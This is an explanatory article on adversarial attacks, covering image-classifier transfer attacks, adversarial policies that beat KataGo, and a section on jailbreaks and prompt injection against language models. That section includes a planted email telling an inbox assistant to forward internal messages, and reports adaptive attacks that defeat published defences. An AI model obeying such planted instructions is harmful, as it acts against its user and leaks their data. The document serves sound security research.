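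So one input can fool a varied group of models, given a strong attack and a budget of 16/255. Fooling a whole group is easier when the models are similar. Wang and colleagues also report a basic attack computed on four convolutional networks at once. By the same arithmetic, at least 98.8% of its images fooled all four, but only 32.2% fooled the transformer ViT, which was not used to compute the attack.

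Larger changes to an input also transfer between models more often. In the oldest and still the cleanest test of this, Szegedy and colleagues kept the pattern of each change fixed and made it stronger. An attacker who must keep the change almost invisible will have fewer inputs that transfer.

Finally, making an unseen model give a particular wrong answer is much harder than making it give any wrong answer. On ImageNet, only one of the 999 wrong labels counts as success in a targeted attack. Wang and colleagues tested some methods with and without a target, again with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and the same budget, but ran the targeted attacks for 300 steps instead of 10.

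| Attack | Goal | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPS | Any wrong label | 99.8% | 98.8% | 90.6% |
| OPS | One chosen label | 84.4% | 19.7% | 13.0% |
| L2T | Any wrong label | 99.5% | 95.1% | 63.2% |
| L2T | One chosen label | 100.0% | 80.5% | 41.5% |

L2T, which learns which distortions to apply to the picture at each step, had the best targeted result against ViT of any method in the comparison, but it still failed more often than it succeeded. The basic attack on four networks at once produced the chosen label for 99.7% of the photographs on ResNet-50 and for none on ViT. An attacker with a surrogate model has a good chance of making an unfamiliar sign classifier commit some error, but making it output "speed limit 80" is much harder unless the surrogate is closely related to the target.

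## Do language models and game-playing programs share the weakness?

Image classifiers make many ordinary mistakes, so their weakness might come from a lack of skill, and a much more skilful program might be harder to fool. The board game Go allows a fair test of this idea. Go programs have outplayed the best humans for years. An attacker can't tamper with the program's input and has to make legal moves. The programs also learn mostly by playing against themselves, so throughout training they face an opponent that is trying to win.

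### A weak player that beats a superhuman one

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. (This is a different team from the Wang and colleagues who compared attacks on ImageNet models.) KataGo combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, with a search that looks ahead before each move. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines per move. The team estimates that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits.

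The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, and when it looked ahead it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. This requires running that network on any position, but not seeing its weights. A beginner would lose every game against a strong version and learn little, so the researchers started the adversary against early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as its win rate rose.

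Their first adversary, trained with only 0.13% as much computing as KataGo, won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. But it won on something of a technicality, by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the scoring rules for computer Go favoured the adversary. When the researchers barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games, and they trained another.

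The new adversary wins on the board by getting KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses just one move before the capture. KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games with 4,096 visits, and still lost 72% of 50 games with 10 million visits, which take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

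The adversary beats KataGo but is otherwise a poor player and loses to human amateurs, whom KataGo would beat. KataGo's strength lies in the kinds of position that come up when good players meet. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019, but as far as the researchers know, none had exploited this weakness.

People can also carry out the attack without a computer. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The same player won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. Other players have since beaten several other leading programs in this way. People can do this because the attack is a plan they can understand and adjust to the opponent, whereas nobody could copy a faint pattern of pixel changes by hand. The adversary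 adjusts less well, and without further training it won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

### Three attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began to start 0.08% of its training games from positions where the ring attack was already under way. By the following May, the original adversary won fewer than one game in 50 when KataGo used even a light search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won again with a slightly different ring.

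Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence again in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, after KataGo had received more than twice as much of the new training. They still found ring attacks that worked. They also found a "gift" attack with no ring, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. This attack won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits, but it worked less well against deeper searches.

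The researchers' second defence took nine rounds. In each, they trained KataGo until its results against the latest adversary stopped improving, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo was good at beating the eight adversaries it had trained against, but the ninth still beat it often. A new adversary that had never played the intermediate versions won 81% of games against it at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. Training this adversary took less than 5% of the computing that had gone into KataGo.

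The third defence changed the architecture. KataGo's developer had suggested that a convolutional network might learn a local way of judging groups of stones that fails for large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, and they rate it "just shy of superhuman" on the website *Adversarial policies in Go*. The ring attack beat it too. Even the original adversary, which had never trained against a transformer, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. These results rule out convolution as the cause. The researchers suspect self-play, because a program that plays only itself may never meet the positions that would expose its error, but they haven't shown this.

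The table shows the results of ring attacks at different depths of search. Each defended program played against an adversary trained to beat it or a closely related program. The two extra figures for the December 2023 network come from *Beyond the Board*, the team's shorter account of the work.

| Program | Visits per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97.3% |
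| KataGo 2022, no defence | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| KataGo May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo May 2023, trained on ring positions | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo December 2023, more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo December 2023, more such training | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo May 2024, more again | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

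More search helped wherever the researchers varied it, but the undefended KataGo needed some 2,400 times as much to raise its share of wins from under 3% to 28%. The defences also helped, though the win rates depend partly on how well each adversary was trained. The May 2024 network did worse than the one from December, most likely because it faced a better adversary.

Attackers also have less of an advantage in computing than the 5% figure suggests. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them. Tseng and colleagues conclude that any fixed attack takes little computing to block, and that training against a large enough collection of attacks might one day protect a Go program fully. The newest version of KataGo they attacked dates from May 2024, so the program may have improved since.

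The result is hard to dismiss because the successful attacks are so similar. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer confirmed that the new adversary and the one that beat the transformer used the same ring idea. A novice can learn to avoid it from a short explanation, but KataGo, even after seeing a great many examples, still failed when the ring was a new size or had different stones inside.

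### What changes when the input is text?

A language model reads text and writes a continuation one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Attacks on it fall into two main groups. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to do something its developer meant it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone other than the user plants instructions in material the model will read.

Prompt injection is possible because instructions and data reach the model in one stream of text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives the example of an assistant that summarises a user's inbox. One of the emails contains hidden instructions to forward the last month of internal messages. If the attack succeeds, the assistant does so as though the user had asked. The attacker doesn't need to know the user, and can send the same email to a thousand inboxes.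 A sign classifier doesn't have this problem, because nothing in a photograph counts as a command.

Text is also discrete. A brightness value can move from 120 to 121, but no word lies halfway between "cat" and "dog", so the gradient often points towards a change that no real word provides. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, describe gradient attacks on language models as still unreliable. One well-known method makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all, to find an addition of 20 tokens. Skilled people regularly do better by trial and error. With images, by contrast, an algorithm that needs little computation beats any human attacker.

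There is also no agreed definition of a "small change" to text. Adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while rewriting the whole sentence may preserve it. Attackers can therefore usually write whatever they like, and most attacks on language models are crafted inputs but not adversarial examples in the strict sense.

It can be unclear whether an attack on a language model has worked, while a misread digit is easy to confirm. SecurityWeek reports a dispute over a researcher's claim to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5. Anthropic replied that some of the outputs didn't come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information already public.

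### Published defences against attackers who adapt

Researchers who propose a defence for a language model often test it on a fixed list of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues instead adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences and used plenty of computing power. The defences ranged from extra instructions in the prompt to retraining the model on attacks. Attack success rates were originally reported as near zero for most of the 12, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For two defences that change the prompt, the standard attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time and the adapted ones more than 95%.

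The team also ran an online contest with over 500 participants, who found a successful attack for every scenario, though the fixed list of attacks had succeeded in none. These results show that the defences can fail, but not how much computing an attack needs, because the researchers deliberately didn't limit it. They also tested most defences on the benchmark each one's designers had used, so the rates can't be used to rank the defences.

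Other teams have found much the same. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that Zhan and colleagues got past all eight injection defences they tested, succeeding more than half the time against each. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that revised its approach over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets from a model. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. With their default safety settings, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each leaked all three secrets, though Claude took longer.

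But one defence in that experiment, ordinary program code that checked each reply before the user saw it, let no secret through in 15,000 attacks. This was a favourable case, because code can easily search for a secret it has been given, while recognising something like dangerous advice would be much harder. *AutoDojo* (2026) likewise found the strongest protection in systems that restrict where an agent's tools may take their inputs from, instead of trying to spot hostile text.

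### What do current models withstand?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it has tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. Experts now take longer to find them, at least for certain models and kinds of request. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that the time rose from minutes to several hours over multiple generations of models.

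Developers report further progress in 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, describes the model as significantly more robust to jailbreaks and prompt injections than GPT-5.6 Sol, but gives no rates. Anthropic published detailed figures the same month. Outside testers from Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to produce working exploits for known software flaws. They found no universal jailbreak and could not get a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, they obtained a complete exploit with the help of a second, less capable model.

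The security company Gray Swan tested models on 1,804 prompt injection attacks from public red-teaming competitions (contests to break a system so that its makers can fix it), choosing attacks that had worked on many models. With up to 15 attempts, an attacker had a 1.0% chance of success against Fable 5.1 and 4.8% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The lowest rate for another company's model was 9.2%, for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and most others were between 24% and 53%. The list of attacks is fixed, however, so the test has the drawback that Nasr and colleagues describe, and Anthropic itself warns that such lists can give false reassurance.

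Anthropic therefore also reports tests with an automated attacker that Gray Swan had trained on the same 40 coding scenarios used in the tests. The attacker had 200 attempts at each scenario. Gray Swan later trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded. "Thinking" means the model writes out its reasoning before it acts. The last column gives the results when a separate check also looks for planted instructions in what the model reads.

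| Model | Older attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, thinking | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Fable 5, thinking | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Opus 5, thinking | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Opus 5, no thinking | 3.61% | 84.94% | 17.00% |
| Sonnet 5, thinking | 0.30% | 19.47% | 15.76% |
| Sonnet 5, no thinking | 0.15% | 40.30% | 37.51% |

Opus 5 with thinking looks fairly safe against the older attacker and very unsafe against the stronger one. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that attacks on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had failed every time in a coding test. Such a score depends as much on the attacker as on the model. Anthropic considers the stronger attacker's conditions easier than those in real life, where attackers don't normally get to practise on the exact system they are targeting and repeated attempts risk detection.

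The share of successful attempts can also understate the danger. The older attacker succeeded in 2.68% of its attempts on Opus 5 with thinking, but succeeded at least once in 27 of the 40 scenarios.

Results are much better when the model operates a computer by looking at the screen. VentureBeat reports a 78.6% chance that at least one of 200 attempts would succeed against Opus 4.6 without safeguards. In September, Fable 5.1 failed at least once in two of 14 scenarios, or about 14%, with 200 attempts at each. The attackers may have differed, but the drop is large. The attack can reach the model through a picture, as it does with an image classifier. But an instruction planted on a screen is quite different from a faint change to the pixels, so these figures don't measure how well the model resists altered photographs.

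### Do larger models or longer thinking help?

Thinking usually helped in Anthropic's tests, but not always. When the models operated a computer, thinking cut attackers' success rate from 3.57% to 0.18% against Opus 5, and from 4.86% to 2.25% against Sonnet 5. In the coding test with the stronger attacker, it halved the rate against Sonnet 5 but slightly raised it against Opus 5. Like search in Go, extra computing at answer time gives useful protection, but a determined attacker can still overcome it.

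There is less support for the idea that greater ability alone makes a model robust. Sonnet 5 is less capable than Opus 5 but held up far better in the coding tests, although with thinking it did worse than Opus 5 when operating a computer. Fable 5.1 outperforms Fable 5 on most tests of ability but did worse when Anthropic gave both models plainly harmful requests without a system prompt or added safeguards. Fable 5.1 gave a harmless answer 94.67% of the time, compared with 96.94% for Fable 5. The difference is small, and Anthropic marks these answers strictly.

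None of these comparisons isolates the effect of size, because the models also differ in their training and safeguards. The Fable models are especially hard to judge because an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead when a safety filter objects to a request. This happened with about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests in the stronger coding test, and every successful attack was on the older model. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself without failing. That is encouraging, but the filter had already removed the requests that looked most dangerous, so the rest may have been easier to resist.

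Attackers gain from better models too. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026) tested a series of increasingly capable models as attackers, from Gemini Flash 3.6 to Gemini 4 Argon, and found that the defending models resisted less as the attacker improved. Success rates can still be low. With a budget of 25 queries to the defending model, one of the paper's automated attacks succeeded in six of 80 scenarios, against two for an existing baseline attack. AISI found that jailbreaks took increasing hours of expert work, but an attacker who can hand that work to a capable model may not have to spend those hours.

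## Why can a small change to an input flip a decision?

The theory of these failures is most developed for the simplest case, in which a faint change to an image makes a classifier choose another label. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that a plain weighted sum has the same weakness, and proposed that deep networks are fragile because they behave too much like one. Some researchers had first suspected nearly the opposite, that deep networks were too nonlinear, with scores that change abruptly between neighbouring images.

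### Many tiny changes that add up

Take a classifier with a single score,

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b,

where the x's are brightness values, the w's are weights and b is a constant. It answers "stop sign" if the score is positive and "something else" if it is negative. The attacker may move each brightness value by at most ε. To push the score down, the attacker lowers every value that has a positive weight and raises every value that has a negative one. Each value then takes ε times the size of its weight off the score, so

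largest change in score = ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε · m · n,

where m is the average size of a weight. The limit ε on each value stays the same however large the picture is, but the total grows with n.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet classifiers, has n = 150,528 values. Suppose every weight is 0.01 or −0.01, and the attacker may move each value by a single brightness step, so ε = 1/255. Changing one value moves the score by only about 0.00004, but changing all of them can move it by about 5.9, enough to turn a fairly confident score of 5 into −0.9. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the answer of GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, by moving its input values by a single brightness step.

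If each value instead moves one step up or down at random, the contributions mostly cancel, as with the sensor noise on the stop sign. The variances of independent changes add, so the typical result is ε · m · √n, or about 0.015. The crafted change is therefore n/√n = √n ≈ 388 times as effective as a typical random one. Fawzi (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved that linear classifiers are more robust to random changes than to crafted ones by a factor proportional to √n.

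This is why tests with random noise miss the problem. The most harmful of a billion random one-step changes would probably move the score by less than 0.1. Stronger noise doesn't help, because a typical random change would need 388 steps per value to match the crafted one, and the whole range from black to white has only 255. Training on noise fails for the same reason. When Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a digit classifier, it got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong. After training with random noise as large as the attack, it still got 86.2% or 90.4% wrong, depending on the kind of noise. Training on crafted changes cut the figure to 17.9%.

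### What the √n ratio leaves out

The ratio applies to robust classifiers too. A classifier could tell all-black pictures from all-white ones by adding up the same 150,528 values, each with a weight of 0.01. Black scores 0, white scores about 1,505, and the threshold is halfway between, at about 753. A crafted one-step change still moves the score by 5.9 and a random one by 0.015, but both are far too small to move either picture's score across the threshold.

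Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024) make this objection in general form in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility*. Almost every classifier, including the best possible one, handles random changes better than worst-case ones, so this gap cannot be what distinguishes neural networks.

What matters is how far the score lies from the threshold compared with the weights:

smallest ε that flips the answer = (distance of the score from the threshold) / (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|).

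For the black and white pictures this comes to 0.5, half the full range. Real classifiers often do much worse. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a weighted sum to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it had an error rate of 1.6% on ordinary digits. With ε = 0.25, which leaves the digits readable, its error rate rose to 99%.

The worked example also assumes that weights stay at 0.01 however many inputs there are. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) point out in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that developers usually start training with weights of typical size 1/√n, to keep the scores from growing with the number of inputs. The crafted change then moves the score by about ε√n, which is 1.5 instead of 5.9 for the 224 by 224 image and 0.2 for a 32 by 32 image. An attacker can still move the score further on larger images, but the shift grows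 with √n rather than n.

### From a weighted sum to a deep network

A deep network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called a bias, and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

If a change to the picture is too small to switch any ReLU on or off, the entire network acts as one weighted sum. The weights in that sum are the slopes of the score at that picture, which make up the local gradient, so the earlier arithmetic applies with slopes in place of weights. Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into an attack, the fast gradient sign method. It computes the gradient of the loss once, then adds ε to every input value whose slope is positive and subtracts ε from every value whose slope is negative.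 They also noted that designers choose nearly linear components such as the ReLU because they make networks easy to train, but that the same property makes the attack work.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the √n growth also holds for most standard deep networks before training, almost regardless of architecture. In their experiments it persisted after training, though a strong penalty on large gradients weakened it. Training past the point of minimum training loss could still improve accuracy slightly, but it severely reduced robustness. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* (2020) shows that, for very wide networks with random weights, a change that flips the decision must be at least of order 1/√n of the input's size. Training changes the weights, however, so we can conclude little about a trained classifier from this proof.

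The linear explanation also becomes less accurate as the allowed change to the input grows. In the ImageNet comparison by Wang, Ge and colleagues, an attack that took ten small steps, recalculating the slopes at each one, fooled ResNet-50 about twice as often as an attack that took one large step within the same limit. The slopes must therefore change considerably within that limit. Linearity explains why a one-step attack works at all, but it doesn't explain why an attack with many small steps almost never fails.

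### A limit on the damage

The gradient describes one picture. A defender would prefer a limit that covers every picture and every possible change, and one can be read off the weights. Let ‖W‖ be the norm of a layer's weights, meaning the largest factor by which the layer's weighted sums can stretch any change, measured by Euclidean length. Let K be the steepest slope of the nonlinear function, which is 1 for the ReLU and 1/4 for the older sigmoid. Bastounis and colleagues give the bound for a plain layered network, which for L layers of weights is

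sensitivity ≤ K^L · ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_L‖.

Call the right-hand side B. A change of length r then moves the list of class scores by at most B · r and changes the gap between any two scores by at most √2 · B · r. If the winning class leads by more than √2 · B · r, this proves that no change of length r can alter the answer, even one found by an attack that hasn't been invented yet.

Moving every value of the 224 by 224 image by one step produces a change with a Euclidean length of 1.52. If the network can't enlarge a change (B = 1), a lead of 2.2 over the next-highest score guarantees that this change won't flip the decision. But the limits for each layer multiply, so ten ReLU layers that can each double a change give B = 1,024, and the required lead rises to about 2,200.

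This method can't prove that a network that falls short of this lead is safe, but the network isn't necessarily fragile. The bound multiplies together the most that each layer can stretch a change, and the layers may not all be able to reach their maximum on the same change. Suppose the first layer multiplies one number by 10 and another by 0.1, and the second layer does the reverse. Each layer has a norm of 10, so B = 100, but together they leave both numbers unchanged. ReLUs that are switched off reduce the true sensitivity further.

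Developers can lower B during training. Bastounis and colleagues mention Parseval networks, which keep each layer's sensitivity below 1, but warn that such a constraint must reduce accuracy in some cases. Szegedy and colleagues' digit classifiers likewise became less accurate as the penalty on their weights grew. Scaling down the last layer doesn't help, because it shrinks the lead as much as it shrinks the bound.

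### Does training lead to fragile networks?

Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a large enough network can represent functions that resist small changes to the input, but ordinary training does not require it to learn one. Many different settings of the weights fit the same training data, and the training algorithm tends to end at some of them rather than others. This tendency is called its implicit bias. Researchers have mostly studied it as a benefit, because it helps explain why networks do well on new data.

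Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) show in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* that it can also do harm. They start from an earlier theorem about ReLU networks trained with standard losses. Once such a network classifies all its training data correctly, further training steers it towards the smallest weights that give every training input a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Strictly, it is steered towards a point that meets the first-order conditions for this minimization problem.

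A version of their example with 10,000 inputs shows why small weights can be a bad sign. Training input i has a value of 100 at position i and zero everywhere else. Half the inputs belong to the positive class and half to the negative. Both networks below have one neuron for each training input and classify all the data correctly, with a score of exactly 1 or −1.

| | Robust network | Fragile network |
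|---|---|---|
| Weight at the neuron's own position | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Bias | −1 | 0 |
| Neuron's output on its own input | 1 | 1 |
| Sum the neuron computes on other inputs | −1, well below zero | 0, about to switch on |
| Change needed to flip an answer | 50 | 2.83 or less |

To flip a positive input in the fragile network, the attacker adds 0.04 at each of the 5,000 positions that belong to the negative class. The neuron for each position switches on and subtracts 0.0004 from the score, so the score falls by 2, from 1 to −1. The Euclidean length of this change is only 2.83. In the robust network, the same change does not affect the score, because the bias of −1 keeps all those neurons off. But the robust network needs larger weights and biases, and training tends towards smaller ones.

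The theorem covers two-layer ReLU networks with any number of neurons. It assumes infinitely small training steps and training inputs that point in nearly perpendicular directions, which limits how many inputs there can be. It applies only to changes to the training inputs, not to new ones. In experiments with many more inputs than the theorem allows, one small change still flipped the network's decision on nearly all of them, but the inputs and labels were random, so the network had no pattern to learn.

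Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, removed two of these limits. Their data form k clusters in d dimensions, with centres in nearly perpendicular directions, and the training set may be much larger than d. The trained network classifies new data well. A robust network would withstand changes of order √d, but the trained one can be fooled by changes of order √(d/k), which are roughly a tenth as large with 100 clusters. The data don't force this weakness, because copying the label of the nearest training example is both accurate and robust if the clusters are tight.

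In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) followed training step by step in a similar setting and found that each neuron comes to respond to the average of all the clusters in its class, whereas a robust network would have a separate neuron for each cluster. This averaging lets an attacker shift an input against every cluster at once. In theory, training with labels that name the cluster as well as the class prevents this. In tests on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, a network trained on the ten classes also resisted attacks better than one trained on the same photographs sorted into two groups of five classes.

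Finer labels aren't a full remedy, since ImageNet models learn 1,000 classes and still fail. The proof is also far from practical conditions, because it requires the number of dimensions to grow at least as fast as the tenth power of the number of clusters. However, the researchers saw the same averaging with ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions.

Gradient descent does not always do this. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, looked for a way to use the bias to make networks more robust. Their later paper, *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (2025), studies clustered data much like that of Frei and colleagues. It proves that with a different nonlinear function, ordinary training finds a network close to the most robust one possible, without seeing any adversarial examples. The function weakens a neuron's output when the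 input points in a different direction from the neuron's weights. With the setting they tested, a neuron that averages 12 clusters keeps only a twelfth of its output on each, while a neuron aligned with one cluster keeps all of it. In the same experiment, a standard ReLU network, a deeper one and a linear classifier all remained fragile.

So gradient descent does not produce fragile networks by itself. The outcome also depends on the loss and on the combination of nonlinear function, labels and data. For linear models, *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) analyses how training on adversarial examples leads gradient descent towards the direction with the largest robust margin. Min and Vidal's proof assumes small starting weights and tight, well-separated clusters, which photographs don't form. None of these theorems predicts how fragile a particular image classifier will be.

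### Feature compression

Another explanation comes from Gao and colleagues, who build on a hypothesis proposed in *An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers* (Xie, Yi and colleagues, 2019). They compare a network with an ideal classifier that assigns each input to the nearest known example. In February, the University of Iowa (2026) publicised their work as mathematical evidence of why advanced AI systems are still easy to trick.

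If two examples from different classes are a distance D apart, the ideal classifier puts its boundary halfway between them, so an attacker has to move an example by D/2. However, the network's score may change fastest in a quite different direction, at an angle θ to the line between the examples. If the slope stays about the same size, an attacker who follows that direction has to move the example only |cos θ| times D/2. At an angle of 84 degrees, that is about a tenth of D/2.

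The team's first theorem shows how the angle can come close to 90 degrees. It assumes d random inputs of d numbers each, each in its own class, and a linear network that outputs exactly 1 for the right class and 0 for all others. The weights for one class must then be at right angles to the other d − 1 inputs, which leaves a single direction. An input has length about √d, but only a part of size about 1 lies in that direction, and the rest has no effect on the score, which is what "compression" refers to. With d = 10,000, the ideal classifier withstands a change of about 70, but the network fails at a few units. Another theorem shows the same √d gap for 2^d inputs in two classes, far more inputs than Vardi and colleagues could handle.

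These theorems depend heavily on the network being linear. In the robust network in the table above, each neuron also outputs exactly 1 on its own input and 0 on all others, but that network isn't fragile, because its biases block small changes. For nonlinear networks, Gao and colleagues obtain the √d gap by modelling the gradients as random directions, which comes close to assuming the misalignment that needs explaining.

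Experiments by Gao and colleagues give the idea some support. They tested an ImageNet classifier on four photographs of English springer spaniels, each paired with the most similar available photograph of an Afghan hound. The attack needed a change of only 6% to 8% of half the distance between the two pictures. The predicted changes, which allow for changes in slope along the way, were close for two photographs and about half the actual size for the other two. Four photographs is a very small sample, and the distance to the nearest hound photograph is a poor estimate of the smallest change that would make a person see a hound.

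The researchers say that more general data, architectures and training methods are needed. A shorter abstract by the same team has a more cautious title, *Feature Compression May Be the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility*, which describes the evidence fairly.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) measures the region of inputs that a network assigns to each class. The researchers studied a network with 94.78% accuracy on ordinary images and 0% under attack. By one measure, the natural images of a class varied in only about ten independent directions, while the network's region for that class extended in far more. This fits the compression account fairly well, because if a class's score doesn't change along a direction, the class region can extend freely along it. A region that extends in so many directions is likely to pass close to images of other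 classes, and the researchers showed in a simplified model that the extra dimensions cause fragility.

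## Why does the same input fool models that were built differently?

The slopes of a network explain why a small change can flip its decision, but not why the same change should also flip the decision of another network whose weights started from different random numbers. Two random directions in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular, so if each network's weak directions were a matter of luck, a change crafted for one network would affect another about as little as random noise does. But in the experiment with the two halves of MNIST, strengthened changes fooled a network trained on the other half far more often than noise of the same strength did. The networks must therefore have something in common, though researchers disagree about whether it lies in the data, in the way networks store what they learn, or in the fact that networks trained for one task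 end up computing much the same thing.

### One linear classifier behind them all

Goodfellow and colleagues gave an early answer in 2014, which was that an attacker doesn't have to aim precisely. When they strengthened a change in one fixed direction, a digit classifier switched to a wrong label and stayed wrong over a wide range of strengths, so the images that fool it fill broad regions rather than tiny pockets. If a second network's loss has gradient g₂, the change δ raises that loss by about δ · g₂, and it fools the network if the increase is large enough. If g₂ is as steep as the first network's gradient but points 60 degrees away from it, a change along the first gradient has half the effect on the second network, and doubling the change makes up for it.

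Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that the gradients point in similar directions because all networks trained with current methods resemble the linear classifier that the same data would produce. A linear classifier gets roughly the same weights from different samples of the data, since otherwise it wouldn't work on new examples. Networks that resemble it would share its weak directions, and they should also tend to choose the same wrong label.

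To test this, the researchers crafted images of digits to fool a deep network, then showed them to two simpler models, a linear classifier and an RBF network. The RBF network responds strongly only to inputs close to stored templates, so it behaves far less linearly. When the deep network and the linear classifier both got a digit wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. For the deep network and the RBF network, the figure was 54.3%. Picking at random among the nine wrong labels would produce a match 11% of the time, but some digits are easier to confuse than others, so the RBF network's figure is probably a fairer baseline than 11%.

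The researchers also averaged the answers of twelve networks trained from different random starts. The group misclassified 87.9% of the digits designed to fool just one of the networks, nearly as many as the 91.1% it misclassified when the digits were designed to fool all twelve.

Goodfellow and colleagues admit that their hypothesis doesn't explain all transfer, and it fits ImageNet less well than digits. It does help explain why a single large step along the gradient fooled the transformer ViT more often than ten small steps did, since the small steps follow the surrogate's curves more closely. However, the attack computed on four convolutional networks almost always made ResNet-50 give the chosen wrong label, but never made ViT do so. If both models were close to the same linear classifier, the attack should have pushed both towards that label.

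### Patterns that people don't see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that the common cause lies in the data. Ordinary training pushes a classifier to use any pattern that predicts the label. A faint texture that no person would notice can predict it as well as a tail or a pair of ears.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. If dogs are labelled y = 1 and cats y = −1, a feature is useful when y · f(x) is positive on average, which means that f tends to be higher for dogs than for cats. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even after an attacker changes every image, within a set limit, to make y · f(x) as low as possible.

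Suppose two features each average 0.5, and an attacker can shift the first by 0.1 and the second by 0.8. The first still averages 0.4, so it is robust, but the second falls to −0.3 and now points to the wrong animal. The second feature is non-robust because it predicts the label on ordinary images but a small change can reverse it. Two networks trained on similar data will probably learn some of the same non-robust features, and a change that reverses one of these shared features will mislead both networks.

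To show that such features exist in real photographs, the researchers built a training set whose labels look wrong to people. For example, they took a picture of a dog, added a small adversarial change that made an ordinary network classify it as a cat, and labelled it "cat", though it still looked like a dog. They altered the whole training set this way, trained a new network only on the altered pictures, and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. Restricted ImageNet, in the last column, is a version of ImageNet with fewer and broader classes.

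| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new label set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Under the fixed rule, every dog in the training set might be labeled "cat", every cat "horse", and so on. A network that learned only from the visible shapes would then call every dog in the test set a cat and score close to zero. The new network scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10, where guessing would score 10%, so it must have learned a good deal from the faint changes.

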